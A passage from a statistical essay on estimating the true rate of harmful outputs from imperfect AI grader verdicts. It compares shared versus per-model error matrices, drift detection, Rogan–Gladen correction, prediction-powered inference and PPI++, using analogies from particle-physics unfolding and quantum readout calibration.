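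These accuracies come only from responses that another grader, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so they do not estimate s and f for ordinary outputs. Every harmless response in the sample is one that StrongREJECT misclassified. If StrongREJECT flags 10% of all harmless outputs, and a second grader flags 80% of those but only 2% of the rest, the second grader's f would be 80% in the labelled sample and 9.8% over all harmless outputs. The audit is therefore good evidence that graders tend to misclassify the same responses, but weaker evidence about how much s and f differ between models. StrongREJECT may also have flagged different kinds of response from each model.

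The labelling standard probably lowered the accuracies too. A score of 3 meant partial compliance with significant caveats, while the HarmBench classifier is designed to flag clear instances of the requested behaviour. Some of its apparent misses may therefore be correct by its own standard.

### A test with known answers

Fiedler studied what happens when evaluators measure a grader's errors on one model and use those measurements to compare two models. The work concerns correctness, not harm, so "positive" means a correct answer, and s is the probability that the grader accepts a correct answer.

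Fiedler's simulations compare two models whose true accuracies differ by five percentage points, using a grader that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers. In the first set, J is 0.05 higher on the second model than on the first, and Fiedler varies its overall level. Intervals from the shared matrix contained the true difference in accuracy less often than they should have even at moderate values of J, and the bias grew as J fell. In the second set, J is 0.3 on the first model, and the difference in J between the models ranges from 0 to 0.3. The bias grew steadily with this difference, and at 0.3 the corrected comparison had a larger bias and lower coverage than the raw verdicts.

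Measuring a separate matrix for each model removed much of the bias, but the estimates were often very noisy. Prediction-powered inference, which uses reference labels from each model under test, kept interval coverage close to 95% throughout.

The simulated drift is a fairly mild type. When J rises in these simulations, s increases by as much as f decreases, so the two parts of the bias partly cancel, and at a true rate of 50% they cancel completely. The style changes that Eiras and colleagues tested moved s and f in the same direction, which causes more bias for the same amount of change.

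Fiedler then used real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, whose answer key shows which answers are correct. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and judged whether the reasoning led to the right answer. A third of the questions served as the labelled sample. Fiedler built the shared matrix from only Qwen's labelled answers, treating Qwen as an existing model and Gemma 3 as a new one with no labels.

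The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject | Grader | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared matrix | 95% interval, shared matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −15.6 to −3.0 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −10.6 to −1.0 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
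| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −7.1 to +37.4 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | −17.7 to +1.1 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +12.2 to +31.9 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | −4.6 to +10.8 |

The shared matrix gave a worse estimate than the raw verdicts in all eight rows, and its interval contained the true difference in only two. Correcting with a shared matrix only divides the raw difference by J, so if drift has shifted that difference in the wrong direction, the correction shifts it further.

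The worst case is biology, where Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and more than 60% of each model's wrong answers. From these rates, the bias formula predicts that the shared matrix will underestimate Gemma 3's accuracy by about 46 points. The actual error was 52 points, and sampling noise in the small labelled sample could explain the difference. An evaluator using the shared matrix would have concluded with high confidence that Gemma 3, the better model, was much worse than Qwen.

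The other methods also had problems here. With Mistral Large, separate matrices gave a difference of −0.2 points, and an interval from −63.5 to +52.8, because J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09. Prediction-powered inference gave the correct direction but overestimated the difference, at 14.9 points.

The drift in biology was obvious from the labels. The difference in J between the two models was 0.29 with one grader and 0.35 with the other, and neither interval came near zero. Mathematics is more worrying. J was moderate for both models, and the intervals for the difference included zero with both graders, yet the shared matrix still produced a confident result in favour of Qwen when the two models were practically equal.

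Looking only at J hid some of the drift. With Mistral Large as the grader in mathematics, s was 6.0 points lower for Gemma 3 (interval 2.1 to 9.9 points), so the drift was detectable from the labels. The estimate of f was much noisier, and including it in J hid the change in s. Engineering is a clearer example. With the same grader, f was 15.9 points higher for Gemma 3 and s was 5.5 points higher. These changes partly cancel in J, and the interval for the difference in J again included zero, but they do not cancel in the bias, which must be between 12 and 36 points whatever Gemma 3's accuracy was.

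Graders of harm may do better than this. J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67 across these subjects and graders, below the 0.814 in the running example, and a higher J would reduce the bias from the same amount of drift. The two models were also close in accuracy, so a modest error was enough to reverse their order. In addition, the answer key covers the final letter, while the graders assess the reasoning. A model that often reaches the right letter through bad reasoning would therefore appear to have a low s even with a perfect grader. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject, so graders of harm can have the same problem.

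### Evidence that error rates carry over

Error rates sometimes stay roughly the same. In the study by Wan and colleagues, six of the eight graders put the two models within one percentage point of each other, as the human labels did. Llama Guard 3's sensitivity changed by at most two points in any of the three styles that Eiras and colleagues tried. In Fiedler's engineering questions, the shared matrix gave a reasonable result with one of the two graders. In each case another grader did badly on the same outputs, so stability must depend partly on the grader.

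The best evidence for current commercial models comes from Timm and colleagues, who split their 600 labelled responses by model:

| Model | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | none to miss |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 95 (2.1%) | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 of 80 (6.2%) | 29 of 92 (31.5%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) | 40 of 163 (24.5%) |

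They conclude that the differences do not affect comparisons between models, though they describe the breakdown as preliminary. The conclusion is reasonable for Gemini and Grok. The intervals for their miss rates overlap widely, and even if the differences in the table were real, using Grok's matrix for Gemini would bias the estimated rate by only about four points in a sample like this one, where half of Gemini's responses were harmful. But with 80 and 65 harmless responses, the standard error of the difference in f is nearly four points, so the data can't rule out a three-point difference. That matters for a model with a low rate of harm, because a three-point change in f nearly doubled the estimate in the running example.

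GPT-5.5 is the exception, because all five of its harmful responses were missed. At the overall miss rate of 28.5%, the chance of that would be about 0.2%. Some of the five may have been labelling mistakes, since a second review reclassified 16 of the 74 misses across all models as harmless. Or a well-defended model's few harmful responses may tend to be borderline and hard to recognise. In that case s would fall along with θ, and a correction based on less safe models would give rates that are too low for the safest ones. GPT-5.5 is still relatively safe, since people found only 5 harmful responses among the 100 they read.

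Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether a correction carries over between versions of a system. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and treated GPT-5's ratings as the truth. They learned how to convert a cheap grader's scores into expected GPT-5 ratings on a base system, then applied the same conversion to other systems. The converted scores were right on average for a clone of the base system, a "premium" version and a version with a different prompt, but were off by 0.31 on average for a system designed to be unhelpful.

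This is encouraging for reusing a correction on a close relative of the original model, but it is indirect evidence about the response matrix. Landesberg and Narayan tested the expected rating given the grader's score, whereas the response matrix gives the probability of each verdict given the true category. Like precision, the expected rating depends on how common good answers are. A correction based on it can therefore fail when only prevalence changes, a case unfolding would handle correctly, and this may partly explain the failure on the unhelpful system. The ratings also measured general quality, and a change in how a model refuses may matter less for quality than for harm.

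## Detecting a changed response matrix and allowing for it

When the grader has only two possible verdicts, its verdicts on the new model provide almost no information about response drift, even though they are the easiest data to check because the evaluator already has them.

### What the verdicts can reveal

As shown earlier, a refolded two-verdict estimate matches the flagged rate p exactly whenever p lies between f and s. In the running example, the flagged rate of 20% is equally consistent with f = 0.16 and a true rate of 4.9%, f = 0.19 and 1.3%, or f = 0.13 and 8.3%. Grading more outputs would measure the 20% more precisely but would not show which value of f is correct.

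A grader that returns scores provides more evidence. K scores give K − 1 independent proportions, and with two true categories θ uses one of them. The other K − 2 can test the matrix. If n_j of N outputs get score j, and the fitted model predicts a share m_j, the usual test statistic is

X² = Σ_j (n_j − N m_j)² / (N m_j)

If the matrix is right, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom. For five scores, a 5% test rejects the matrix when X² exceeds 7.8.

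Suppose the first two columns below describe a grader, and a new model's true rate of harmful outputs is 5%. The last two columns show two ways the model's harmless outputs might differ from those in the labelled sample.

| Score | Harmful | Harmless, labelled sample | Harmless, more middling scores | Harmless, 5% resemble harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% | 56% | 57.1% |
| 2 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 19.25% |
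| 3 | 13% | 10% | 14% | 10.15% |
| 4 | 30% | 6% | 6% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 4% | 4% | 6.3% |

In the first kind of drift, 4% of harmless outputs move from a score of 1 to a score of 3. In 1,000 outputs, about 140 then get a 3, while the best fit with the old matrix predicts 102. The test detects this drift in more than 90% of batches if the evaluator knows the old matrix exactly. The drift has little effect on the estimated rate, which is 6.1% instead of 5%.

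In the second kind of drift, the scores of 5% of harmless outputs follow the same distribution as those of harmful ones. This shifts the harmless column toward the original harmful column, and a rise in θ shifts the overall score distribution in the same direction. The old matrix therefore fits perfectly, with an estimated rate of 9.75%, and the test rejects it no more often than it would without drift.

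This contrast would appear with other numbers too, because a maximum-likelihood fit splits any small drift, to a close approximation, into two parts. The part along the difference between the columns biases θ, and X² measures the remainder. The test therefore responds to the part of the drift that does not bias θ. A rejection is still a useful warning, because a new writing style is likely to cause both parts, but a good fit is only weak evidence that θ is unbiased.

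Physicists have the same problem with richer data. In their work on machine-learning-based unfolding, Zhu and colleagues simulated two quantities, each measured twice, and unfolded them using the wrong detector resolution. The result was clearly wrong, but after refolding it matched the observed data about as well as the correct solution did.

Changes in the harmful column are even harder to detect when harm is rare. If a fifth of the harmful outputs in the example moved from a score of 5 to 3, the estimate would fall from 5% to 3.5%, and the test would detect the change only about 16% of the time.

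The test is weaker still when the matrix is estimated. In the running example, the columns come from 326 harmless and 270 harmful labels, and a test that treated them as exact would reject an unchanged matrix more than half the time. Simulating X² with Dirichlet draws of the columns corrects the false alarm rate, but it lowers the chance of detecting the first kind of drift to roughly 40%.

### The cost of checking with labels

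Labels from the new model can detect drift that the verdicts hide. When harm is rare, the check should concentrate on f, which causes most of the bias. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the number of harmless labelled outputs needed to distinguish f₁ from a known f₀ is

n = [1.96 √(f₀(1 − f₀)) + 0.84 √(f₁(1 − f₁))]² / (f₁ − f₀)²

The table applies this to the HarmBench classifier, with f₀ = 0.16 and a true rate of 4.9%.

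| f on the new model | Error in the corrected rate | Harmless labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | +3.5 points | 1,200 |
| 0.22 | +7.0 points | 320 |
| 0.26 | +11.7 points | 120 |

Small checks easily give false comfort. With 100 harmless labels, an evaluator would miss a three-point rise about 85% of the time.

The first row is also optimistic because it treats the old f as known. In the running example, the old f is estimated from 326 harmless labels and has a standard error of two points, so even with unlimited labels from the new model, the evaluator would detect the three-point rise only about 31% of the time. With equal numbers of labels from the old and new outputs, the evaluator would need about 2,500 of each. Fiedler points out that the labels needed to justify sharing a matrix offset part of the saving from sharing it.

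An evaluator can count false alarms with less human reading by grading about 1,300 outputs and having people read only the flagged ones, which would number fewer than 300. Dividing the false alarms by the total number of outputs gives f(1 − θ), which is close to f when harm is rare. The calculation requires some confidence that the grader isn't missing most of the harm. In the running example, any sensitivity above 50% would leave less than a percentage point of uncertainty in f.

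The smallest change that matters depends on how much error the evaluator can accept. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Rules for Parallel Calibration and Drift-Resilient Maintenance*, apply this reasoning to the control settings of a quantum processor. They tracked seven settings for about two days and calculated, for each, the ratio of hourly drift to measurement uncertainty and the share of the allowed gate error that the drift would use up. Drift in qubit frequency was the easiest to detect, at 4.4 times the measurement uncertainty, but drift in a coupling strength with a ratio of 2.6 used up more of the allowed error (6.8% against 3.9%). The share of allowed error is the better guide for graders too. To keep the bias in the running example below one point, f can change by at most about 0.86 points, and detecting a change of that size would take nearly 15,000 harmless labels.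 The corresponding number is about 3,200 for the grader that Timm and colleagues built, which has a false-positive rate of 2.3%.

A developer may update the language model behind a grader, so that the same outputs get different verdicts. Rerunning the grader on the existing labelled sample reveals this kind of drift without new human labels. The comparison is sensitive because both versions grade the same outputs. If the updated grader flagged 10 more of the 326 harmless outputs and reversed no other verdicts on them, f would have risen by three percentage points on that sample, and random changes in verdicts would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.002).

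### Separate matrices for different kinds of output

If the drift comes from a feature that a program can recognise, such as output length, evaluators can use a separate matrix to correct each kind of output, as they can for different types of harm.

In the earlier example, where the grader flagged 2% of short refusals and 30% of refusals followed by discussion, the pooled matrix gave corrected rates of 0% and 14.7% for two models with a true rate of 4.9%. Suppose all the harmful outputs are long and the grader catches 97.4% of them. Among the long outputs of the first model, whose refusals were short 90% of the time, the flagged rate is 52.9%, and correcting it gives

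(0.529 − 0.30) / (0.974 − 0.30) = 34%

Long outputs are 14.4% of the total, so the overall rate is 4.9%. The same calculation also gives 4.9% for the second model.

Using a separate matrix for each group makes the estimate of f in each group less precise. With 163 harmless labels for long outputs, the uncertainty in f alone gives the second model's rate a standard error of about 4 points. Separate matrices also don't correct for differences within a group. For example, two models could write equally long refusals, but one might use a tone that the grader mistakes for compliance.

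### Treating the matrix as uncertain

When no recognisable feature explains the drift, the interval should at least be wide enough to allow for it. In a footnote to his 2010 paper, D'Agostini suggests that physicists who are unsure which simulation settings are right can do this simply by drawing from several response matrices, weighted by their confidence in each.

In the running example, an evaluator might give a weight of one half to f = 0.16 and one quarter each to 0.12 and 0.20. The corrected rates are 4.9%, 9.4% and 0%, respectively. Their weighted average is 4.8%, close to the original estimate, but the standard error rises from 2.8 points to about 4.3. The weakness is that the evaluator chooses both the list and the weights, and a matrix missing from the list has no influence.

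A hierarchical model learns the spread from data. It gives each model m its own false-positive rate, for example

log[f_m / (1 − f_m)] = μ + τ ε_m

where μ is the average over models on the log-odds scale, τ measures how much models differ, and ε_m is a standard normal variable. The sensitivity gets a similar equation. A new model without labels is then another draw from this distribution.

If f varies between models with a standard deviation of three points, the standard error in the running example rises from 2.8 to 4.5 points. More labels from old models and more grading cannot reduce it below 3.5 points. Labels from the new model help more. One hundred labeled harmless outputs from it would give an estimate of its f with a standard error of 3.7 points, or 2.3 points when combined with a well-estimated average f for other models.

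Gelman and Carpenter used this kind of model for the Santa Clara survey, and their results depended heavily on the prior for the variation between studies. An earlier analysis, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), gave an interval of 0.3% to 2.4%, compared with the survey team's 0.7% to 1.8%. Most of the extra width came from letting the test's error rates vary between laboratories.

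The spread of f between models is hard to estimate from only a few of them. Even if f were measured exactly on four models, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from about 0.6 to 3.7 times its estimate. The four commercial models in the report by Timm and colleagues had false-positive rates between 0% and 6.2%, based on 340 harmless responses. A rough calculation from these counts gives a between-model standard deviation of about two percentage points, which would add about 2.7 percentage points of error to a corrected rate near 5%. The counts are also compatible with no variation between models.

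A single labelled sample from one model gives no information about the spread, τ. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a paper on estimating disease prevalence, describes the hierarchical approach, but its motivating example had only one dataset for measuring the test's errors, so the paper used a prior based on that dataset. An evaluator in the same position has to take τ from other graders or assume a value.

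### Bounds on the true rate

Bounds avoid choosing any probabilities. The evaluator states a range for s and a range for f, and reports every true rate that they allow. The Rogan–Gladen estimate falls when either s or f rises, so the extremes are at the corners:

lowest θ = (p − f_max) / (s_max − f_max)

highest θ = (p − f_min) / (s_min − f_min)

with negative values set to zero. For a flagged rate of 20%, the results are:

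| Range of f | Range of s | Bounds on θ |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 90% to 99% | 4.8% to 5.4% |
| 13% to 19% | 97.4% | 1.3% to 8.3% |
| 13% to 19% | 90% to 99% | 1.3% to 9.1% |
| 0.6% to 22% | 38% to 97% | 0% to 52% |

The sensitivity hardly matters in the first three rows. Allowing for chance variation in the flagged rate as well widens the bounds in the third row to 0% and about 12%. The last row uses values from different studies of the HarmBench classifier. The range in that row is too pessimistic if the evaluator knows something about the new model's outputs, but it shows how little a published matrix guarantees on its own.

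Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, applies the same idea to early COVID-19 data, assuming sensitivity lies between 70% and 95%. The bounds hold even if sensitivity varies within that range, which is what an evaluator needs when s differs between models.

Stoye also explains why the assumptions should be about sensitivity rather than the probability that a negative result is correct. Manski and Molinari had assumed that this probability was between 60% and 90%. That implies at least 10% of the people who tested negative were infected, so the lower bound on the infection rate would be above zero even if nobody tested positive. Assuming a range for a grader's precision would cause the same problem, because it restricts the true rate before any data are collected.

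Bounds can be tighter if the evaluator knows which values of s and f occur together, as *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows for medical tests. The evidence on graders doesn't tighten them much, because s and f moved in the same direction in the style experiments by Eiras and colleagues, and θ is most extreme when both are low or both are high. A survey in Ontario, *Assessment of population infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Ontario, Canada*, combined the values this way, using high sensitivity with low specificity for its low estimate and the reverse for its high one.

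Bounds make the assumption easier to inspect than a hierarchical model does, but they don't show which values inside them are more likely. With one grader and a few labelled models, bounds are probably the more honest choice.

### Closure tests

In a closure test, the standard check on unfolding, physicists simulate events with a known true distribution, pass them through a simulated detector, unfold the result and see whether they recover that distribution. Vischia (2020), in *Unfolding by Folding*, does this first with the distribution used to build the response matrix, then with a shifted distribution.

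Both versions keep the detector's response fixed, so they correspond to a prevalence shift. *Unfolding Quantum Computer Readout Noise* (Nachman, Urbanek and colleagues, 2019) uses a variant that reweights the starting distribution until its refolded version resembles the data, then unfolds that refolded version with the original matrix. This measures the bias from stopping early. With two categories, a fully converged correction is algebraically guaranteed to pass any of these tests on expected counts, so passing doesn't show whether the detector's response has drifted.

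A test by STAR, a particle physics experiment, is a better template. STAR had two sets of simulated events, one for each of two magnet settings. In STAR's *Update 05.25.2018* (2018), a physicist unfolded each set with the other set's response matrix, and also with its own matrix and a combined one.

The equivalent test for graders is to correct one labelled model's flagged rate with another model's matrix and compare the result with the human labels. The two Llama models in the study by Wan and colleagues would fail this test with both the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI's. An evaluator with labels from several models can leave out each model in turn, correct its flagged rate with a matrix from the rest, and use the typical error to set τ in a hierarchical model.

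### Unfolding with nuisance parameters

Physicists allow for errors in the simulated response matrix. *Comparison of unfolding methods using RooFitUnfold* describes the matrix as depending only on the measuring device "to first approximation", with some dependence on the physics model used to simulate events. Traditionally, physicists change the simulation settings, repeat the unfolding and report how much the result changes. A more recent approach estimates those settings together with the true distribution, treating them as nuisance parameters, which are unknown quantities that affect the measurement but are not what it is meant to find. *Systematic Uncertainties in Unfolding Considering the Likelihood Formalism* (2025) covers ways of doing this for binned data.

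Zhu and colleagues extended the approach to unbinned data. They took simulated events from the CMS detector in which two jets of particles fly apart with nearly equal momentum. They wanted the distribution of the sum of the two momenta, but did not know how strongly the detector blurred each momentum. They could estimate the blurring from the difference between the measured momenta. This difference should be close to zero whatever the sum is, so its spread comes mostly from the blurring.

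Each iteration updates the estimate of the true distribution, as in D'Agostini's procedure, and then the estimate of the blurring parameter. The parameter's true value was 1.7, and the simulation's default was 1.0. The algorithm estimated 1.62 and recovered the distribution well, while unfolding with the default did not. However, the likelihood can have several peaks when the response is unknown. From starting values of 1.0 and 1.1, the estimate got stuck near 1.35, with a visibly worse fit, so Zhu and colleagues ran the algorithm from several starting points and kept the best fit.

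The method needs either a measurement that depends on the nuisance parameter but not on the truth, or outside information about the parameter. A flagged rate alone provides neither. A second grader may not provide the extra measurement, because graders tend to misclassify the same responses, and two of them could agree because they made the same mistake.

Control prompts are more promising. An evaluator could ask every model a fixed set of innocent questions about dangerous subjects, such as how anthrax vaccines work. Almost all the answers should be harmless, so the share the grader flags is close to a false-positive rate and needs few human labels to measure. If the grader flagged 8% of 1,000 answers from an older model and 11% of 1,000 from a new one, the difference would be 2.3 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of drift. It is less certain how much f would have changed on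 the harmful requests, because answering an innocent question is different from refusing a harmful one. Evaluators would have to check, using models whose answers humans have labelled, that the two false-positive rates rise and fall together.

### Measuring the matrix again

Quantum computing researchers are in the best position because they can measure the response matrix directly. At the end of a calculation, the computer reads each quantum bit, or qubit, as 0 or 1, sometimes incorrectly. According to *Simulating Condensed Matter Physics on Quantum Hardware* (2026), correcting these errors is usually treated as unfolding with a response matrix.

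To measure the matrix, Nachman and colleagues prepared each of the 32 possible bit strings on five qubits of an IBM machine 8,192 times, reading it out immediately each time. They note that the matrix is specific to one computer under one set of operating conditions and changes over time. They also checked whether a single pair of error rates could describe all the qubits. The overall rates were 3.2% for reading a 0 as a 1 and 7.5% for the reverse, but the rates for individual qubits differed from these by about half. The state of the neighbouring qubits mattered less. Comparing how much variation each feature explains in this way is also useful for deciding which kinds of model output need separate matrices.

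The errors drift, as *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026) notes, so experimenters repeat the measurement often. *Branch-Resolved Characterization of Feed-Forward Error in Dynamic Teleportation via Classical Choi Shadows* (2026) measured the readout errors before and after each batch and used the average in later analysis. *Thermalization Across Scales on a Digital Quantum Processor* (2026) ran calibration circuits during every experimental run and found that the error rates for some qubits differed significantly from those IBM had reported.

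The closest equivalent to a prepared state is an output whose category the evaluator already knows. Rerunning a grader on its old labelled sample before and after each evaluation follows the quantum routine, but it detects only changes in the grader. To test how a new model's style affects grading, evaluators could adapt Eiras and colleagues' method by having the new model rewrite labelled responses in its own words. If the original labels still fit almost all the rewritten responses, people would need to check only a sample of them.

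Preparation is imperfect in both fields. The operation that sets a qubit to 1 occasionally fails, and Nachman and colleagues suggest estimating the effect by adding simulated noise to the matrix and unfolding again. With language models, the failures would be less random. A well-defended model may refuse to rewrite harmful text or quietly remove the dangerous details, which would make the grader's sensitivity look too low.

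Evaluators also cannot learn from rewritten responses how often the new model refuses briefly and how often it adds a discussion, and f can depend heavily on that mix. They would have to measure f separately for each kind of refusal and estimate the mix from the model's real outputs.

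## Labelling outputs of the model under test

An evaluator who labels a random sample of the new model's own outputs can estimate θ without relying on an old response matrix. The simplest estimate is h, the share of the n labelled outputs that are harmful. It is unbiased, with variance θ(1 − θ)/n. But it does not use the grader's verdicts, which may cover thousands of other outputs from the same model.

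### Adding the grader's verdicts

Let p_L be the flagged rate on the n labelled outputs, and p the flagged rate on the N outputs without labels. Prediction-powered inference measures the grader's average error on the labelled outputs and subtracts it from the flagged rate on the rest:

θ̂ = p − (p_L − h)

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give its variance as

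p(1 − p)/N + Var(verdict − label)/n

where verdicts and labels are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If the grader raises many false alarms, the second term can be larger than θ(1 − θ)/n. Using the grader then makes the estimate worse than the labels alone.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this with a weight λ that controls how much the verdicts count:

θ̂ = h + λ(p − p_L)

Setting λ to 0 gives the labelled average, and setting it to 1 gives plain prediction-powered inference. The weight with the smallest variance is

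λ* = Cov(label, verdict) / [(1 + n/N) Var(verdict)]

and the variance is then

[θ(1 − θ)/n] × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

where ρ² is again the squared correlation between label and verdict. This is never larger than the variance of the labelled average, although in practice the evaluator has to estimate λ*, which adds some error.

Suppose a model like the one in the running example produces 10,000 outputs, and people label 500 of them at random:

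| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Harmless | 81 | 389 | 470 |
| Total | 110 | 390 | 500 |

The labelled average is 30/500 = 6.0%. The grader flagged 22% of the labelled outputs and 20% of the other 9,500, so prediction-powered inference gives 20 − (22 − 6) = 4.0%. For PPI++, the covariance is 29/500 − 0.06 × 0.22 = 0.0448 and the variance of the verdicts is 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.1716, so λ* is about 0.25 and the estimate is 6 − 0.25 × 2 = 5.5%. The next table adds the Rogan–Gladen estimate, with s and f taken from the same 500 labels.

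| Method | Weight λ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled average | 0 | 6.0% | 1.06 points |
| PPI++ | 0.25 | 5.5% | 0.95 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 4.0% | 1.71 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.26 | 3.5% | 2.14 points |

Only about a quarter of the flagged outputs are harmful, so two extra percentage points of flags in a random sample usually come with about half a point of extra harm. PPI++ subtracts that half point, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate subtracts two and a half points. The larger correction would be right if the two groups of outputs had different true rates of harm, as outputs from two models might. Here the groups are random parts of the same set, so most of the difference in their flag rates is probably chance variation in false alarms.

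### What each estimate assumes

Lee and colleagues compare five estimates by what must be the same in the labelled and test outputs for each one. The table shows the estimates for the running example, where 45.3% of the labelled responses are harmful and the classifier flags 20% of the new model's outputs. The new model's true rate of harmful outputs is 4.9%.

| Estimate | What has to stay the same | Result |
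|---|---|---|
| Raw flagged rate | Nothing, but p must equal θ | 20.0% |
| Labelled average | The harmful-output rate θ | 45.3% |
| Prediction-powered inference | The grader's average error, p − θ | 12.4% |
| Conditional calibration | Precision, and the harmful share of unflagged outputs | 18.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | s and f | 4.9% |

Only the last row remains valid when θ changes. The grader's average error is p − θ = f − (1 − J)θ, which depends on θ unless the grader is perfect. So if the labelled outputs have a harmful-output rate of θ_L, prediction-powered inference is off by (1 − J)(θ_L − θ) on average, which is 7.5 percentage points here.

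Conditional calibration multiplies the flagged rate by the precision, then adds the unflagged rate multiplied by the harmful share of unflagged outputs in the labelled sample. Both the precision and this share depend on θ, as precision did in the shortcut that Gao recommends. The calculation is exactly one step of the iterative Bayesian update, starting from the labelled sample's rate of 45.3%. Further steps with the same s and f would lower the estimate to 4.9%.

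Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation that fixed the true rate at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. Prediction-powered inference would be biased by up to 10 percentage points at the error rates they used, according to the formula above.

The evaluator can remove the problem for every method that uses labels by picking a random sample of the test outputs from the model under test and getting a label for every output picked. The labelled and unlabelled outputs then come from the same model and the same prompts, so they have the same θ, precision, s and f, apart from chance. Response drift also stops mattering, because the labels measure the grader's errors on this model.

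### Sharing labels between models

Prediction-powered inference needs new labels for every model, so an evaluator might try to reuse the labels from an older one. Fiedler shows that doing this correctly turns the method into the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Let the labels come from model C, with harmful share h_C and flagged rate p_C, and let the new model A have flagged rate p_A. The estimate for the new model is

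θ̂_A = h_C + λ(p_A − p_C)

If both models have the same response matrix, the expected difference in flagged rates is J(θ_A − θ_C). The estimate is then right on average only if λ = 1/J. The labelled counts also satisfy p_C = f + J h_C, when f and J are estimated from those counts. Substituting for p_C gives

θ̂_A = h_C + (p_A − f − J h_C)/J = (p_A − f)/J

which is the Rogan–Gladen estimate. The instability of that estimate with a weak grader is therefore a cost of sharing labels, and no other formula of this kind avoids it. As J approaches zero, 1/J grows without limit. With the model's own labels, λ* goes to zero instead, and PPI++ falls back on the labelled average.

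Fiedler's case study suggests that it is better to spread labels over the models when the response matrix is not stable. With the same total number of labels split between the two models, PPI++ gave intervals that contained the true difference in seven of the eight comparisons, compared with two using the shared matrix.

### How precise the estimates are

With random labels from the model under test, all these methods are unbiased or nearly so, and the choice between them depends on variance. If grading is unlimited, the variances per label, relative to the labelled average, are (1 − ρ²)/ρ² for the Rogan–Gladen estimate and 1 − ρ² for PPI++. For the HarmBench classifier they are:

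| True rate | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 13.5 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate does badly here because it uses the labels only to estimate s and f. It does not use the labelled average, the share of labelled outputs that were harmful, which is direct evidence about θ. PPI++ uses the labels in both ways. With unlimited grading, it weights the labelled average by 1 − ρ² and the Rogan–Gladen estimate by ρ². At a true rate of 5%, the labelled average gets four-fifths of the weight.

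*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves the ordering for large samples. Prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate unless the grader is perfect, and optimally tuned PPI++ has the smallest variance any regular estimator can reach. Maximum likelihood also reaches this minimum, as does an estimator that replaces each verdict with the fraction of labelled outputs with that verdict that are harmful, then averages over all outputs. The latter estimator is conditional calibration with labels from the model under test, and it also gives 5.5% in the worked example.

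The paper tests the ordering on simulated sets of 2,000 outputs. The simulations varied the true rate from 10% to 90% and sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%. They used about 20, 100 or 200 labels and repeated each setting 1,000 times. When sensitivity equalled specificity, PPI++ gave 90% intervals that were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of prediction-powered inference. With a grader that was 60% accurate in each category, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased with only 20 labels.

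A second test used human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models on Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as graders, and a random tenth of the votes served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful.

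These results are convincing for the settings tested, but the graders were weak. J was between 0.2 and 0.6 in the simulations and between 0.14 and 0.46 in the sample the paper reports for the votes. With the HarmBench classifier and unlimited grading, the Rogan–Gladen interval would be only 1.2 times as wide as the PPI++ interval at a true rate of 50%, and 2.3 times as wide at 5%. The labels were also always a random part of the test data, so the tests could not show the Rogan–Gladen estimate's one advantage. The paper leaves changes between labelled and test data to future work.

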